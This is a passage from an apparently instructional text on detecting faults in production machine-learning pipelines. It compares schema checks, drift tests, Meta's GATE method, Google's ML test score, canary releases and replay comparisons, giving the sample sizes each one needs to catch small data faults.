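The software computes the same statistics for each new batch and raises an alarm if the batch breaks a rule. Suppose a feature is normally present in 90% of cases and the schema requires at least 80%. A faulty join between two tables then leaves it present in only 60%. The pipeline fills the gaps with a default value, which raises the loss by 0.01 on the 30% of cases that lost the feature.

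The average loss rises by only 0.003. With the usual 10,000 predictions a day and a standard deviation of 0.6, the team would need about 627,000 cases in each window, or 63 days, for an 80% chance of detecting that. To detect a change in coverage from *c*₁ to *c*₂, it needs

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,[\,c_1(1-c_1)+c_2(1-c_2)\,]}{(c_1-c_2)^2}$$

which is about 29 cases per window, or four minutes of traffic. The check has to come before the step that fills the gaps.

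Smaller falls are harder to detect. The 80% rule would never flag a drop in coverage to 81%. If the team instead compared each day's coverage with the previous day's, it could reliably detect a fall of about 1.2 percentage points. Detecting a fault that removed the feature from 0.5% of cases would take about 58,000 cases per window, or six days, compared with 251 days for the average loss in the earlier example. If the feature is normally present in every case, a single missing value is enough to raise an alarm.

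A schema check can also miss a fault if someone lets the software infer the rules again after the join has broken, because the new rules will allow 60% coverage.

### Comparing training data with live data

The most exact comparison is the replay check, which recomputes the features of individual live cases. Breck and colleagues recommend counting how many features disagree and how many cases each disagreement affects. If the team can't match individual cases, it can compare the two distributions. For a feature with a fixed list of values, one simple measure is the largest change in the share of any value:

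$$d = \max_v\,|p(v)-q(v)|$$

Here *p*(*v*) is the share of training cases with value *v*, and *q*(*v*) is the share of live cases with that value. If 12% of training cases and 5% of live cases are emergencies, *d* is at least 0.07.

A limit on *d* can be more useful than a significance test when there is a lot of data. At 10 million cases a day, if a value's share moves from 10.0% to 10.1% between two days, the change is about 7.5 standard errors. A significance test would almost certainly raise an alarm, although the change probably doesn't matter. A limit of 0.01 would not flag this change, but it would also miss any fault that corrupted fewer than 1% of the values.

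Software can also test the training program by running it on random cases that obey the schema. If the schema allows a past duration of zero and the program takes the duration's logarithm, the result is minus infinity, and the test fails before any real patient is involved. Breck and colleagues found that a simple test of this kind, training for a single step on random data, catches many common programming mistakes. It wouldn't catch code that returns a wrong but plausible number.

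Inferred rules need a lot of editing. *Auto-Validate* (2021) tested the rules that two tools suggested for real production data, without letting anyone correct them. Google's tool raised false alarms on over 90% of the columns that contained text, and Amazon's on over 20%. For instance, a tool that lists the values it has seen will treat tomorrow's date as an error. *Auto-Validate* instead infers a pattern, such as a month followed by a day and a year. Both companies intend engineers to review the suggestions, so these figures measure how much work the review would take rather than the false-alarm rates of a well-maintained system.

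### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A schema describes features one at a time, so it is little help with images, where no useful rule applies to a single pixel. Researchers have therefore looked for general tests of whether new inputs come from the same distribution as old ones. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many such tests on datasets of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The researchers altered the datasets with changes such as adding noise, rotating images or removing most examples of one digit.

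Each method reduced an image to a few numbers and then tested whether those numbers had changed. The best method overall used the probabilities that an ordinary image classifier gave to its ten labels. It applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each label's probability, with a Bonferroni correction. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of cases at or below each value.

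The table shows how often this method detected a change, averaged over the different alterations.

| Share of images altered | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The smallest share they tried, 10%, is 20 times the 0.5% in the running example. A fault that affects a random share *p* of cases can move a cumulative distribution by at most *p*. With 10,000 cases in each window, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm at a gap of about 0.019, so a fault usually has to affect roughly 2% of cases to be detected. Detecting a fault that affects 0.5% would take about 148,000 cases in each window, even if the fault moved the distribution by the full 0.005.

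The tests also detected changes that did no harm. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The tests correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. The tests even detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right.

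To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second model to pick out the new images that looked least like the old ones. People could then label those images and see how often the original classifier was wrong. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But the method relies on harmful cases looking unusual, and a case with a swapped room label looks ordinary.

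### What later benchmarks found

Repeating these tests every day makes their settings more important. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that never changed. One of the five methods was the population stability index, which is common in credit scoring. It sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up the changes in their shares:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

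The index exceeded the usual alarm limit of 0.2 on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than two with 200. With ten bins and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/50, or 0.18, close to the limit.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised less than one false alarm in 30 days, and detected a large shift in people's ages on at most 90% of the days when the shift was present. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never detected the shift with its default settings. The detailed results show the same number of false alarms with and without a Bonferroni correction, although Singh concludes that the correction substantially reduced them.

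Methods that monitor a model's errors face a similar trade-off, and they also require known outcomes. *What Changed?* (2026) looked for settings at which several of these methods would raise no false alarms on simulated data that didn't change. At such a setting, one method, a relative of the CUSUM chart, missed every example of one kind of real change. Two others raised false alarms at every setting tried.

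Newer methods are designed to respond only to harmful changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) bases its alarms on disagreement between models. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to a type of model that makes predictions from a table of examples without retraining. Its method, CALD, briefly trains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on some older cases with known outcomes. If the model can do both easily, the new cases are probably unlike the old ones.

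One study compared CALD with 15 other methods on 14 datasets, in batches of 128 cases. A change counted as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. One harmless change made the model 9.4 points more accurate, yet 12 of the 15 other methods raised an alarm on every batch.

The method that did best in *Failing Loudly* raised an alarm, on average across the datasets, for 88% of the batches with harmful changes and 53% of those with harmless ones. The better of two versions of CALD raised an alarm for 95% and 43%, respectively. The researchers gave CALD an advantage by using examples of the changed data to choose one of its settings for each dataset, but they report that a fixed setting performed similarly on average.

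### Why these tests can't measure harm

Suppose the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, and let *M* be the set of inputs on which the model is wrong. When the distribution changes from *P* to *Q*, the error rate changes by

$$Q(M)-P(M)$$

Only movement into or out of *M*, the set of cases the model gets wrong, changes the error rate. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and a new clinic changes the mix among the cases it gets right, the error rate stays at 10%, even if 30% of the traffic has moved. If 3% of the traffic moves from cases the model gets right to cases it gets wrong, the error rate rises to 13%. A test of the inputs would detect the first change much more easily. Nguyen and colleagues prove a similar result for their own kind of monitor and conclude that the monitor can't match harm perfectly.

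Input tests can also miss a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, as with the heart operations described earlier. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude engineering errors from the scope of their method. An alarm from an input test is therefore a reason to investigate, but the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the model still works.

### Reducing false alarms at Meta

A large recommendation system can have tens of thousands of features, so some are almost always broken. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem at Meta. The company's pipelines already checked data against schemas, but many corrupted batches still got through. Engineers had abandoned an earlier tool because they had to adjust its thresholds by hand.

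The new method, GATE, aims to warn only about days when the data would make a retrained model worse. It works as follows:

1. It summarises each feature each day with six statistics, including its coverage, its average and its number of distinct values.
2. It measures how far each statistic is from its average over the previous week, in standard deviations.
3. It groups features that usually move together and averages these deviations within each group, so that one problem doesn't produce hundreds of alarms.
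4. It compares the day with the most similar earlier days that had no failure, and raises an alarm if even those are very different.

The last step prevents many false alarms about weekends, because a Saturday can match an earlier Saturday instead of having to resemble Friday.

The researchers tested GATE on two pipelines, with about a month of data from each. They counted a day as a failure if the model's loss rose by a set amount, its probabilities became inaccurate, or clicks fell sharply. They set each method's threshold so that it caught 90% of failures, then compared precision, the share of alarms that were real. GATE's precision was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier method on the first pipeline and 1.3 times on the second.

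These are large gains, but they come from very few failures. Under the strictest definition, the first pipeline failed on about five days (17%), so a method had to catch all five to reach 90% recall. The second pipeline failed on 44% to 59% of days, depending on the definition, so raising an alarm every day would have had that same precision with perfect recall.

GATE also helped engineers find a bug after several days of searching. The model used more than 10,000 features, and most had at least one unusual statistic. The most unusual group was mostly audio features, which pointed to a fault in the sound.

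Averaging deviations across a group of features can hide a fault, much as averaging the loss does. In a group of 100, the average deviation is normally about 0.8. If one feature deviates by 15 and the others behave normally, the average rises only to about 0.94. Shankar and colleagues note that an engineering bug typically breaks a single feature, so grouping could hide such bugs, although a fault in a shared source would affect the whole group.

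### Scoring a team's tests

Breck and colleagues used Google's experience to compile 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test manually and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A team with totals of 6, 5, 4 and 1 therefore scores 1, which Breck and colleagues take as a sign of possible serious gaps in reliability. A score above 3 suggests testing strong enough for a critical system, and one above 5 is exceptional.

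One of the tests checks whether any table that supplies a feature has gone longer than a set limit without an update. This test would have caught the Google Play table that wasn't updated for six months, but it would miss a job that ran on time and copied the same old data.

Of 36 teams interviewed at Google, no more than 80% used any one test. The check for differences between training and live features was among the least common, although such differences had caused problems for many teams. One team discovered during its interview that a thousand-line file that created its input features had no tests. Another had no way to notice bad predictions confined to one country. Some teams assumed that the larger service supplying their data would find any errors, but that service might not check for what they needed.

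The score shows which precautions a team has taken. Breck and colleagues say it matched other impressions of Google's systems, but they don't report whether teams with higher scores had fewer faults.

### Releasing a new version gradually

Many faults come from a new version of the model or its software. In a canary release, a team first sends the new version a small share of traffic, then increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This quickly reveals a model that won't load or produces impossible numbers. Breck and colleagues found canary releases popular at Google, mainly among teams whose release software made them easy. One team without such software tried it once and found it so painful that they vowed never to do it again.

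A canary release is much worse at revealing small faults. If the new version gets 1% of 10,000 daily predictions, it handles 700 cases in a week. Comparing the average loss on those cases with the average on the remaining cases gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 0.064. A fault that raises the loss by 0.3 on each case it affects would have to affect 21% of cases to cause a rise that large. If it affected 0.5% of cases, the team would have to run the canary for almost 35 years to have the same chance of detecting it.

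The release still limits the harm, because that fault would spoil three or four predictions in a week instead of 350. Both versions also run on the same days, so weekends and holidays affect them alike.

The team can learn more by running the old and new versions on the same saved inputs and comparing their outputs. If only the surrounding software has changed and the model is deterministic, any unexpected difference is a fault. Testing 321 cases gives an 80% chance of finding a fault that affects 0.5% of cases. A retrained model is harder to check because many of its predictions should change. If retraining normally changes 5% of predictions and a bug raises that to 5.5%, the team needs about 31,000 cases from a normal retraining and as many from the new one to detect the increase. These comparisons can use old requests and don't require outcomes, but they won't reveal a fault that both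 versions share.

Breck and colleagues recommend tight limits when comparing a model version with the previous one, to catch sudden drops in quality. They recommend looser limits on its validation results, to catch slow declines over many versions. If outcomes are available, they also suggest applying limits to each important slice of the data. For example, the error in a slice might have to stay below 5% and differ by less than 1% from the previous version's.

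### Which check finds which fault?

In the table, we assume that each fault affects a small share of cases, except drift, which may affect many. The first three checks need outcomes. Data validation here includes schema rules, checks on the age of data tables and comparisons of input distributions.

| Fault | Average loss | Loss by feature | Loss by slice | Data validation | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
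| Missing values | Usually misses it: the good cases dilute the bad ones | Catches it if the model relied on the feature, which stops lowering the loss | Catches it if most of the gaps are in one slice | Catches it if the check runs before defaults fill the gaps | Catches it if the training pipeline still has the values |
| Stale table | Usually misses it: the damage builds up slowly | May catch it: the feature gradually becomes less useful | May catch it: new products or users often suffer most | Catches it by checking the table's age, since old values can look valid | Misses it if both paths read the same old table |
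| Swapped labels | Usually misses it, as in the swapped-room experiment | Catches it: the wrong label starts to raise the loss | Catches it if the slices separate the swapped groups | Misses it if the groups are equally common, because every value is valid | Catches it only if the swap affects one path |
| Wrong units | Often misses it: few cases change, and some errors may cancel | Catches it if the feature matters, most clearly with outcomes plotted separately | Catches it if one source or country causes the error | Catches it if values leave their range or their distribution shifts enough | Catches it only if the two paths use different units |
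| Drift | Catches it if the total effect is large, but doesn't identify the cause | Often catches it and suggests which feature to investigate | Catches it if the change is concentrated in one slice | Catches changed inputs, but not a changed relation to outcomes | Misses it: both paths process the same changed world |
| Serving error | Usually misses it if few requests go wrong | Catches it if the error corrupts an input the model uses | Catches it if the slices record the server or software version | Catches it only if the live inputs look different | Catches it: the live and recomputed results disagree, though random variation can obscure this |
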